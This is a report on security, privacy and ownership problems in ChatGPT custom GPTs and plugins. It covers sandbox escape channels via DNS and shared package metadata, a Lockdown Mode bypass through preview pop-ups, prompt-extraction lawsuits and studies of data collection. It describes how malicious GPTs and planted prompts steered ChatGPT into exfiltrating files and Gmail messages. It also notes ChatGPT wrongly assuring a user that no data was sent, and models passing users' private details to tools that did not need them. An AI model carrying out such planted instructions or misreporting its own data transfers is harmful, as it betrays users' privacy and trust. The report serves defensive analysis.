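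A sandbox can also separate users without separating the apps they use. ChatGPT used to give each user a separate sandbox, but all the GPTs that a user ran shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* explains that one GPT could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another. For example, a malicious horoscope GPT could have read a contract uploaded to a legal-advice GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

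### The hidden way out of ChatGPT's sandbox

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, which let code in the sandbox send data to an outside server even though the sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections. OpenAI fixed it in February 2026.

The weakness was that the sandbox still allowed DNS lookups, which computers use to find the address behind a website's name. A lookup can travel to a server that belongs to the name's owner, so the name can carry small pieces of data out and the answer can carry some back. Network engineers have long known about this technique.

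The researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. In their demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results containing a patient's name, described some symptoms and got an ordinary medical assessment. Meanwhile, the GPT sent the patient's identity and the assessment to the researchers' server. Builders normally can't view users' conversations, but this flaw let a dishonest builder get around that restriction.

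The user saw no approval request, because neither the model nor the software treated these lookups as a data transfer. When the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said it hadn't. A model's answer can't show whether data was sent, because the model may not have information about what the underlying software allows.

Check Point Research found that an attacker could also use the channel to run commands inside the sandbox. The results went to the attacker without passing through the model, so the model's safety training couldn't block them.

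OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point published its report on March 30. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reported that it was unknown whether anyone had. These accounts are compatible because users would have seen nothing unusual during an attack, so a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that no attack took place.

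### A channel between different people's sandboxes

Check Point Research published another finding by Alexey Bukhteyev on September 8, 2026. He had found a flaw that connected the sandboxes of different ChatGPT accounts, which should have had no way to communicate.

Code often needs software packages that other people have written. OpenAI didn't want to give the sandboxes direct internet access, so it let them fetch packages from an internal service. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the sandboxes' credentials also let code write short notes in the information attached to a package, and code from another account could read them. Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard.

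This was a failure of least privilege. The sandboxes needed to read packages, but not to write anything that other customers could see. Removing that ability would have closed this channel without affecting the service's main purpose.

The attack worked only if the victim first opened a shared conversation, pasted in a malicious prompt or used a malicious custom GPT. The victim's session could then read a task that the attacker had left in the shared notes, carry it out and save the result there. In one test, ChatGPT read emails from a victim's connected Gmail account and passed them to the attacker's account.

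Gmail's permission check worked as designed, because the victim's session was allowed to read her mail. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point called the flaw a "coerced insider" because the attacker manipulates an agent that already has access instead of breaking in.

The victim saw a normal answer to her question. The only clue was a label beside it, which ChatGPT recorded only after it had read the data, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). Such a label might help someone investigate a theft, but it can't prevent one. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved.

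Check Point also linked this service to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. medianet reports that the researchers had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in. If they are right about the link, the service was also a danger outside the laboratory.

Gulf News' *ChatGPT security flaw raises concerns over private data* points out that how much an attacker could steal depended on what the victim had connected. If she had not connected her email, the attacker could not steal emails this way, but her conversation and its files were still at risk. Customers can therefore apply least privilege themselves simply by disconnecting services they no longer use.

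IsolateGPT's design assumes that the platform hosting the apps is trustworthy and uncompromised. Both of these flaws were in the platform's own systems, so IsolateGPT's test results don't show whether it would have protected against them.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a much stricter setting for people who handle sensitive information. It introduced the setting for enterprise customers and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* lists the features that the setting limits or turns off, including live web access, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

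Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, when private data leaves ChatGPT. A planted instruction can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page, and it can still make an answer wrong. If a hotel's page contains text designed to make ChatGPT recommend the hotel, Lockdown Mode may not prevent the bad recommendation, but it should make it much harder for the same text to make ChatGPT send the customer's passport details to the hotel.

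The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supports this approach and notes that the restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker might manipulate. He also concludes that if some users need this setting, ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less convenient. Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks* reports that on personal and self-serve Business accounts, the mode blocks live connections and any action that changes something in an outside service. The travel plugin could probably still explain the agency's policies, but it couldn't check tonight's prices or book a room. OpenAI says the setting isn't for everyone, and most of the agency's customers would have little reason to use it.

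Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode too. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written, and it keeps the preview in a sandbox inside the user's browser or desktop app. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that pop-up windows from the preview could escape this sandbox. Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply to content in those windows.

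Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that an attacker could exploit the flaw with a malicious custom GPT. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, chatting with the GPT was enough for it to send the user's messages to the attacker. The attacker could also show the user a fake ChatGPT update, but she would have had to click a link to download any malware.

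OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions behind the problem on September 18, 2026. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the technique no longer worked.

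## What apps collect and what users agree to

An app can pass on a customer's private details without an attack or a software flaw. Actions are designed to send information to outside services, and the model generates the contents of each request during the conversation.

### From the chat to the builder's server

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT whether her passport will still be valid in May and types in all its details, including the number. Later in the same chat she mentions her divorce, brings in the travel app and asks it to book a room in Lisbon. The model fills in the booking action's fields from everything it can read:

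| Field | What the model might send | Does the agency need it to hold a room? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel and dates | The hotel she chose, for two nights in May | Yes |
| Guest's name | Her full name, copied from the passport details | Yes |
| Identity document | Her passport number | No |
| Special requests | "Quiet room, first trip since her divorce" | Only the quiet room |

The agency still can't open the chat, as OpenAI promises, but the agency's server now has her passport number and the remark about her divorce. The agency could store these details, forward them to the hotel or leave them in a log that its web developer reads. OpenAI doesn't audit what the agency does with them, and the agency's copies remain even if she deletes the chat.

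The server may also handle the data carelessly. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed 10,655 MCP servers, the kind that plugins connect to, and found that 12.4% had code that could leak private information. The percentage reflects risks, not actual leaks, and some of the information belongs to the developers, such as passwords they wrote into the code.

### What actions ask for

In 2024, when someone used a GPT with actions, the browser's messages to OpenAI's servers typically included each action's schema. Wei and colleagues recorded this traffic for 1,568 GPTs and used a small language model to sort the requested data into personal details, conversation text, financial data and health data. Of these GPTs, 738 (47%) collected conversation text, such as the user's question. This is often unavoidable, since a search service needs the user's query.

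To look for unnecessary collection, the researchers gave the model each app's instructions and the data its actions requested. The model flagged 18 of 1,293 apps, and the researchers confirmed 8 by hand, or 0.6% of all the apps. Six of the eight collected email addresses they didn't need, although three of those six let users leave the field blank. One app for making online résumés asked for a password even though the service generated its own, so users might have given away a password they used elsewhere. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the researchers thought an app that sent emails for its users didn't need the sender's address, but a recipient might want to reply.

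The true share is probably higher than 0.6%, because the researchers checked only the apps that the model had flagged and couldn't reach the services behind four of those. More importantly, they counted only apps that asked for too much data and missed any that received too much without asking for it. For example, the model can put a passport number in a field called "query" or "notes". Shayesteh and Wilson (2026), cited in *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026), found at least one loosely defined text field in 36.9% of 2,344 action descriptions.

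In a larger study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected about 119,000 GPTs in May 2024 and examined the 4,592 actions in them. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an action, so most apps couldn't send data to an outside service this way. About half of the actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected at least ten. The table shows some of the results.

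| Data | Share of GPTs with actions that collected it |
|---|---|
| Search queries | 46.5% |
| Web addresses | 25.6% |
| Email addresses | 6.5% |
| API keys | 6.1% |
| Names | 3.8% |
| Exact addresses | 0.7% |
| Passwords | 0.7% |
| Medical records | 0.1% |

The researchers emphasise that 9.1% of these GPTs collected passwords, keys or other security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. Most of them collected API keys, and few collected passwords. One app, Cax TaskPal, asked for a username and password. Its stated reason was OAuth, which doesn't normally require apps to collect them.

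Some builders had also added advertising. Healthy Chef, a recipe app, had one action that found recipes and another that served advertisements. The first received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while the second received the whole question, including details about the user's health. Another advertising service, AdIntelli, was in 3.5% of the GPTs with actions, so it could have linked one person's activity across several apps. OpenAI now bans advertisements in published plugins.

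### What the privacy policies left out

OpenAI required a privacy policy for each action but not for the GPT as a whole. A user of an app with three actions might therefore have had three policies to read, and the app's page didn't show which actions it contained.

Many of the policies were useless. Wu, Jaff and colleagues looked at policies that appeared at least four times in their collection. Of the actions using these, 27% linked to an empty policy, 5.3% to OpenAI's own policy, and 3.8% to a tracking pixel, a tiny image that records who opens a page.

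The researchers then had a model compare the data each action collected with that action's policy. They report that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed what they collected, but this figure is unreliable. It seems to include policies that described the data only vaguely, which would make it too high. But the model also missed many disclosures. Accuracy figures from a human review of its verdicts on 625 items imply that it wrongly faulted about half of the items that the policies did cover. An action seems to have needed a pass on every item to count, so these mistakes could have lowered the figure considerably.

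The same accuracy figures imply that about three-quarters of the reviewed items did lack a proper disclosure, so the broader finding that policies left out most of the data still holds.

### What the model adds

Builders may receive more data than they ask for, because models tend to include any detail that might help. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only the city and the date, but the model sends it the hospital's name and full address, which suggests that the user has cancer.

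Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks. Between 81% and 88% of the models' requests to outside tools contained at least one private detail that the tool didn't need. Instructions to share as little as possible lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. The test was small, and all three models date from 2024.

Fu and Fu tested four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. They also built ArguShield. Before a request is sent, it checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. It then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. In their hotel-booking example, the model takes the user's passport number from a stored profile, and ArguShield stops it from being sent unnoticed.

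The table shows averages for the four models. The high-risk tasks had stricter limits on who should receive what.

| Protection | Private values wrongly sent (ordinary / high-risk tasks) | Tasks completed (ordinary / high-risk tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% / 76% | 97% / 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% / 4% | 75% / 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% / 6% | 97% / 97% |

The privacy instruction prevented the most disclosures, but with it the models failed a quarter or more of the tasks, perhaps because they also left out details that the tools needed. ArguShield's completion rate assumes that the user approves every request to share data. When a simulated user refused every request, the models still completed 93% of the tasks, so most tasks didn't need the withheld details. For the most serious kinds of data, including government identity numbers, ArguShield let through 2% or less without requesting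 approval.

These tests show that a model can complete a booking and still disclose too much, which makes the problem easy to miss. None of them involved ChatGPT or real customers, so they don't measure how often the travel app would send a passport number.

An agent that operates a website for a user can also reveal information about them without typing it. *SPILLage* (2026) counts clicks and filter choices as disclosures because the website can observe them. If an agent selects only wheelchair-accessible rooms, for example, that choice reveals something about the customer's health. Removing irrelevant personal details beforehand improved the agents' task success by up to 17.9%.

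### What users and builders believed

Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024 for *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*. Nine had built GPTs for the public, eight had some experience building apps (mostly for themselves), and six had only used them.

The interviewers asked where data went when someone used a GPT without actions. Thirteen people thought only OpenAI collected it, three thought partner companies might receive it too, and seven thought the builder could see it. The seven were wrong, because the builder of such an app sees only its rating and the number of conversations. Four of the seven had tried building apps themselves, but none of the nine public builders made this mistake.

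Many people realised that actions sent data to other companies, but they were unsure what data. Some thought an outside service might get everything, even their login details. One man assumed that a research app would send only an article's title and summary, even if he had typed his name by accident. His assumption is more dangerous, because the model might well include the name.

People who built and used GPTs worried less about apps without actions because they knew builders couldn't read the chats. They were still wary of apps made by strangers. Building for others made some of them feel more responsible for privacy, but six participants thought protecting it was OpenAI's job. One builder said his app was "just a freebie" for now, but he would feel responsible if it made money.

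Some users expect the builder to protect them, some builders expect OpenAI to do it, and OpenAI tells users to choose only services they trust, so it is unclear who is responsible for protecting users.

The interviews also help explain the poor privacy policies. One builder copied the standard policy of a service he had connected to his apps. Another did not learn that he needed a policy until he was making his GPT, and he had ChatGPT write it. With 23 participants, Ma and colleagues can show what kinds of misunderstanding exist but not how common they are.

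### Whether clicking "allow" is informed consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The travel app's customer can agree to something at up to three points, and these agreements meet the definition to different degrees.

A user may first connect an account. The sign-in page can show which company they are dealing with and what access it wants, but not what the model will send, because the model hasn't written the request yet.

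She can also read the privacy policy, where she might learn that the agency collects names and travel dates. But even a careful policy is the same for every customer, so she can't learn from it that the model is about to copy her passport number from an earlier message.

The approval request shown before an action runs comes closest to informed consent, because ChatGPT has by then prepared the data it will send. If it shows the exact values and the recipient, the user can notice a passport number among them and refuse. If it shows only the recipient's web address, the user agrees to the contact without knowing what data will be sent. Choosing "always allow" means approving future actions before their data has been prepared.

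A click is also weak evidence that a user understood what they agreed to. One participant in Ma and colleagues' interviews clicked by mistake while making an invitation, and the app unexpectedly opened her calendar. Others skipped privacy documents. But some participants approved each request separately, and one said he would close an app that tried to contact a website he didn't expect.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary permission systems don't suit agents that act by themselves. They propose studying how people decide what to permit and training a model to manage permissions accordingly. This could spare users many permission requests. But the GDPR requires a clear statement or action from the user, so even a correct prediction that she would agree does not count as consent.

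However, the GDPR also lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data to carry out a contract, which would normally cover the customer's name and dates. Asking her to approve those separately would only give her more prompts to answer. It would make more sense to ask about unusual details, as ArguShield does. It asked about roughly a fifth of the values in completed tasks.

### Who is responsible for the passport number

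If the agency is in the EU, Article 5 of the GDPR limits how it can collect and use data, whether or not the customer clicked "allow". The agency must collect data for a specific, stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one (purpose limitation). It must also limit the data to what that purpose requires (data minimisation).

The agency needs a name and dates to hold a room. The hotel may need to see a passport at check-in, because some countries require hotels to register foreign guests. That doesn't give the agency a reason to store the passport number weeks earlier. Using the remark about her divorce to advertise holidays for single people would be worse, since she wrote it for a different purpose.

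The GDPR makes whoever decides why and how to use personal data responsible for it. The agency decides what its server stores, so it is responsible for keeping the number even if the model sent it without being asked. It should delete the number and change the action so that this is less likely to happen again. The agency would have these duties even if the app were free. The law exempts purely personal activities, but that probably wouldn't cover an app published for strangers.

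OpenAI's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. The agency chooses the fields, but OpenAI runs the model that fills them in and the software that determines when to ask for approval. If the two companies jointly decide why and how the data is sent, Article 26 makes them joint controllers. They would then have to agree on who handles which duties and tell users the main points of that agreement. The customer could exercise her rights against either company. If they make these decisions separately, each is responsible for its own part. Responsibility depends on what each company controls, so a statement that OpenAI doesn't audit outside services isn't enough to settle the question.

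Wu, Jaff and colleagues found that OpenAI also gave builders too little help with their privacy duties. They found no opt-out controls when they tested GPTs in places where privacy law gives people a right to opt out of certain uses or sales of their data.

OpenAI's rules for published plugins are much closer to data minimisation. A tool may request only the information its task needs, and it must not ask for the full conversation or try to reconstruct it. Builders must publish a privacy policy stating what data they collect and why, who receives it and how long they keep it. The rules also prohibit collecting government identifiers such as social security numbers, which almost certainly excludes a passport field.

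A reviewer can check a plugin's fields before publication but can't see what the model will later write in them. The travel agency should therefore remove the special requests box as well as the passport field. It could instead offer a short menu of choices, such as a quiet room, a cot or a room near the lift. A customer with an unusual request would have to contact the hotel herself, but the model would have nowhere obvious to put her passport number.

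## Who owns an app's instructions and files

A competitor who extracts the travel agency's system prompt can build a rival app in minutes by pasting the text into a new app and publishing it under a similar name. The copy would probably handle ordinary questions well, since the GPTs that Wei and colleagues rebuilt gave answers very close to the originals'. It couldn't use the agency's booking server, so customers would get the same advice but not the agency's rates.

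### Copies in the app stores

Imitation is common in app stores, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it starts with an extracted prompt. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, searched 785,129 apps in six stores, including the GPT Store, Poe and Coze. They counted 3,509 squatting apps, which use a popular app's name or a slight variation, and 9,575 clones, which copy another app's text.

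| What matched | Apps |
|---|---|
| Identical public descriptions | 8,765 of 785,129 |
| Identical instructions | 1,058 of 785,129 |
| Both identical | 209 of 785,129 |
| Instructions at least 95% the same, character by character, but not identical | 1,637 of 42,544 |
| Instructions with nearly the same meaning | 2,113 of 12,048 |

Most of the clones seem to be apps with the same public description, which anyone can copy from a store listing. Shared instructions would be better evidence of prompt theft, but the researchers could compare the instructions of only a small minority of apps. They scraped their data from the stores, so a copier could probably have read many of those instructions there too. FlowGPT had 1,396 of the 1,637 near-identical apps.

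The counts don't show who copied whom, either. The most used "clone" had 27.5 million conversations, and it may well be the app that others imitated. Many of the shared names are also too ordinary to prove copying. For example, 214 apps had the same name as a popular app, "Prompt Engineer".

The study's summary reports malicious behaviour, including phishing and malware, in 18.7% of squatting apps and 4.9% of clones. The detailed results are less alarming. The researchers checked 347 squatting apps by hand and found that 65 broke the rules, about 57 of them by steering users towards sexual, violent or illegal material. Only one linked to an unknown website. A clone of the travel app would therefore be more likely to take some of the agency's customers than to infect their computers.

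The agency could first complain to the platform. OpenAI prohibits copycat designs and impersonation in published plugins, and it tells builders to use only intellectual property that they own or have permission to use. It also discourages very generic names. A complaint costs little, but OpenAI decides the outcome. To go to court, the agency needs a legal right in whatever the competitor took:

| What the competitor took | Copyright | Trade secrecy |
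|---|---|---|
| The full wording of the instructions | Likely, if a person wrote them with some originality | Possible, if the agency protected them |
| The 12% margin rule | No | Possible, if the agency protected it |
| The negotiated room rates | Not in the prices themselves | Strongest case, if the agency kept them confidential |
| The preference for partner hotels | No | Weak, because the recommendations reveal it |

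### Copyright in a prompt

Copyright protects the original wording of a text but not the ideas, methods or facts in it. The agency would have a reasonable claim if the competitor copied three pages of its instructions word for word, but none if he took only the idea of asking families about their children's ages before suggesting a hotel. Having a model rewrite the whole prompt makes copying harder to prove, although a close paraphrase can still infringe.

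Very short prompts may not be original enough for copyright. US copyright also requires a human author, so builders who had ChatGPT write their instructions may own only the parts they wrote or substantially changed themselves.

US law separately prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A sentence asking the model to keep its instructions confidential seems a doubtful example, because it only states a limit. An access check on a server would be a much better example.

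### Whether an easily extracted prompt can be a trade secret

Trade secret law can protect ideas that copyright doesn't. Under the main US law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the agency would have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The competitor must have acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it works).

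Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, so one successful extraction doesn't prove that the agency was careless. But most of the GPTs in Wei and colleagues' study had no protective wording, so their builders would have little evidence of reasonable measures to show a court. Even the agency's confidentiality sentence might not be enough, because such wording often fails. A court might take into account, though, that a builder on ChatGPT can't add much other protection.

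Whether a prompt can be secret when most users could extract it depends on whether extraction is a proper means of obtaining it. If it is, a prompt that leaks after one simple question is readily available to competitors and probably isn't a trade secret. If extraction is improper, its ease matters less, because weak protection doesn't entitle anyone to take the prompt. Effort also matters, since a prompt that takes a hundred carefully designed attempts to extract is harder to call readily available than one that any curious customer can get.

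### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

An early lawsuit raised these questions but didn't settle them. OpenEvidence runs an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions. According to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025), it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian rival, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts on February 26, 2025.

In its complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had tried many times to get its system prompt, in some cases by adding a request for it to an ordinary medical question. Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get past a ban on non-medical use. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI trade secret case OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical complaint* (2025), OpenEvidence said the aim was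 to build a "copycat" platform. OpenEvidence's claims covered trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, deceptive business practices and access to copyrighted material.

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. It argued that the prompt wasn't secret because Pathway had just asked the assistant for it, as any member of the public could, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway called this lawful reverse engineering through a public interface. But Pathway also argued that it had obtained nothing and that the prompt remained confidential, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*.

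A defendant can argue in the alternative that the public could get the prompt by asking and that its own requests for the prompt failed. If Pathway's requests failed, they are poor evidence for the first argument. The failure would still help Pathway, because a claim for damages normally requires it to have actually acquired, used or disclosed the secret.

OpenEvidence's amended complaint, filed on August 21, 2025, dropped the trade secret and copyright claims but kept the breach of contract claim. Steptoe points out that this left open whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the suit ended soon after it began, unlike other Massachusetts cases that reached decisions on the merits. The allegations against Pathway therefore remain unproven.

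OpenEvidence also sued Doximity, another company with products for doctors, alleging that senior executives had posed as physicians and asked OpenEvidence's assistant for the "secret code", according to Beck Reed Riden. Troutman (2025) asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. No court seems to have answered that yet.

### When asking becomes improper

Both suits involve questions put to a chatbot and an alleged lie about who was asking. The lie is easier to judge because the Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. If a competitor lied about being a doctor to a company that admits only doctors, a court could rule against him without deciding whether it is legal to ask a chatbot for its prompt.

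A lie told only to the chatbot is a less clear case. An attacker might open the public travel app and claim to be its developer. This is dishonest, but the lie misleads a model instead of a person, and the attacker already had permission to use the app. Asking directly, without lying, looks most like reverse engineering. Chambers expects that if courts accept that description, new companies will enter the market with products built on competitors' information. Builders might respond by strengthening their defences, which would also make their prompts more likely to qualify for protection.

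The number of questions could matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using software to take millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website could be improper because of the scale, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The travel agency could make a similar argument against a competitor who used a script to request prices for 300 hotels in every week of the year. That argument would be much harder to make against someone who got the whole system prompt with one question.

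In the EU, trade secret law also requires the holder to take reasonable steps to protect the secret. It generally allows people to observe and test a product that is available to the public, unless they have a valid duty not to acquire the secret. A contract can create that duty, so the outcome may depend on the terms of use.

### Contracts and computer-misuse law

A contract claim doesn't require the prompt to be secret. The agency would have to show that the competitor accepted terms prohibiting extraction, broke them and caused a loss. OpenEvidence was in a good position to argue this because it ran its own service under its own terms.

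The builder of a custom GPT is in a weaker position. The competitor's agreement is with OpenAI, and the agency usually can't enforce a contract between two other parties. OpenAI could suspend the competitor's account for breaking its terms, but that wouldn't compensate the agency. The agency's own terms could cover its booking server if customers must accept them before signing in, but a competitor can ask for the system prompt without signing in.

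Computer-misuse law is poorly suited to a chatbot that is open to everyone. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to get. Whether a hidden prompt is off limits is debatable if the app outputs it on request. Using someone else's login, which OpenEvidence alleged had happened, is much closer to what the law was written to prohibit.

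### The case for reading the prompt

The travel agency's customer has her own reason to want the instructions: they make the model recommend partner hotels first, and she may think its advice is neutral. EU consumer law already requires traders to disclose when a hotel has paid for a higher place in search results. The agency can meet that requirement by labelling the partner hotels, without revealing its margin. If it doesn't label them, an extracted prompt may be the customer's clearest evidence that the agency favours them.

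Researchers also need to read prompts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that an instruction never to refuse a user could weaken a model's safety rules. Checking a published app for such an instruction requires reading its prompt or testing the app extensively.

Some companies make this easy by publishing their prompts, as xAI has done for Grok and Anthropic does for its Claude apps. These companies have less to lose than the agency, because a competitor with their prompts still doesn't have their models. The agency uses a model that anyone can use, so its instructions and rates are much of what makes its app different.

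People also post extracted prompts in public collections, which are useful for comparing how companies instruct their models. But a prompt protected as a trade secret loses that protection once competitors generally know it, even if the person who first leaked it still owes the builder damages. A collection may also include a password or an API key, like the mapping key that Yang and colleagues found in a travel-planning prompt.

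Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. This works well for flaws that a patch can close, such as the sign-in flaws Salt Labs found. It works less well for a leaked prompt, because a competitor who has read the prompt still knows it after a patch. A private warning still gives the builder time to replace a key or move a price rule to a server. Researchers who test thousands of apps can report the weakness to the platform and publish leak rates without the prompts.

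There is a good case for publishing an instruction that is itself harmful, such as one telling a chatbot to hide a hotel's safety record. EU trade secret law has an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the computer-misuse law, but companies can still sue.

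### Files the builder doesn't own

Builders can also infringe copyright themselves. Shen and colleagues found explicit notices against copying in more than a quarter of the leaked PDFs they reviewed. A builder who uploads a guidebook makes a copy of it, and the app may then give long passages to strangers. Buying the book doesn't give the builder permission to copy it or distribute those passages. Some uses may fall under exceptions such as fair use in the US, but a builder whose app replaces the book would have a weak defence.

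The same applies to confidential documents. The agency's contracts with its hotels may forbid it to share their rates. If so, a leaked spreadsheet could make the agency liable to the hotels, and the agency could also lose an advantage over competitors.

Moving to a plugin can make an old mistake worse, because every customer who receives the ZIP file gets a complete copy of the guidebook. Builders should check who owns each file before migrating it.

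### Whether users can read a plugin's skills

OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists separate permissions that builders can give users to chat with a custom GPT, view its settings or edit it. Users could only chat with GPTs in the store or shared by public link, so they couldn't open the instructions, although they could often extract them.

Plugins don't have such a clear division:

| Who has the plugin | Can they read its skills? |
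|---|---|
| Someone who receives the ZIP file | Yes, including the reference files |
| Someone who can edit it in a workspace | Yes, since the editor opens each skill's instructions and files |
| An administrator of a workspace where a member created a skill | Can view and download the skill |
| Someone who installs it from the public directory | OpenAI says users can review the skills, but not whether this includes the full text |

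OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* calls the submitted files a "public package", so the agency should assume that anyone who installs its plugin can read its instructions. OpenAI's *Skills* explains that ChatGPT loads a skill's complete instructions when a request matches the skill. A user could therefore try to extract them with the usual prompt extraction methods, even if the directory shows only a summary.

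This weakens any claim to trade secrecy, because a company that hands its instructions to customers without a confidentiality agreement can hardly say it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. The agency could still claim trade secrecy for any pricing rules it keeps on its server.

Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so it survives publication, but builders can accidentally give up much of its protection. OpenAI's sample plugin file sets the licence field to "MIT", which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work. OpenAI tells builders to replace the sample values, but a builder who forgot to change this one might have trouble objecting to a clone.

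### Building on someone else's platform

Owning an app's text doesn't give the builder a right to keep the app running. OpenAI has replaced its system for outside builders twice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) describes the first change, when OpenAI asked developers to turn their plugins into GPTs. Developers had built thousands of plugins by then, and some complained that GPTs could do less than plugins.

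Some of the complaints in 2026 are about losing access. On OpenAI's community forum, a discussion of access concerns about the migration grew from 44 replies in mid-October to 112 by November 18. Other builders wrote about plugins they couldn't delete or withdraw, and one called a month of migration work a dead end. Another said that OpenAI had rejected a medical plugin although similar ones were in the directory. Forums attract people with problems, so these posts can't be used to estimate how many builders were affected.

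OpenAI has since dealt with at least one complaint. In mid-November, a builder objected that Plugin Creator, OpenAI's tool for making plugins, could not delete skills or files. OpenAI now describes a visual editor that can remove skills.

Builders also object to the cost. Vickey, in *Are Custom GPTs Going Away*, writes that a small business might have to buy at least two ChatGPT Business seats to keep creating GPTs, which would double its bill. He had made hundreds of GPTs and began copying their instructions and files into a folder he controls.

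Google will convert users' Gems into skills automatically, according to Digital Trends' *Google Gemini now lets you turn repeated workflows into reusable Skills*. On ChatGPT, a builder has to start the migration and can't edit the old GPT afterwards. enlinea.pe reports that if the builder does nothing, OpenAI suggests that users continue their work in a ChatGPT project with their own instructions and files.

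OpenAI also doesn't let builders sell subscriptions or digital content through a published plugin, though customers can sign in to an account they already pay for. A builder whose only product is a good set of instructions would have to sell it elsewhere.
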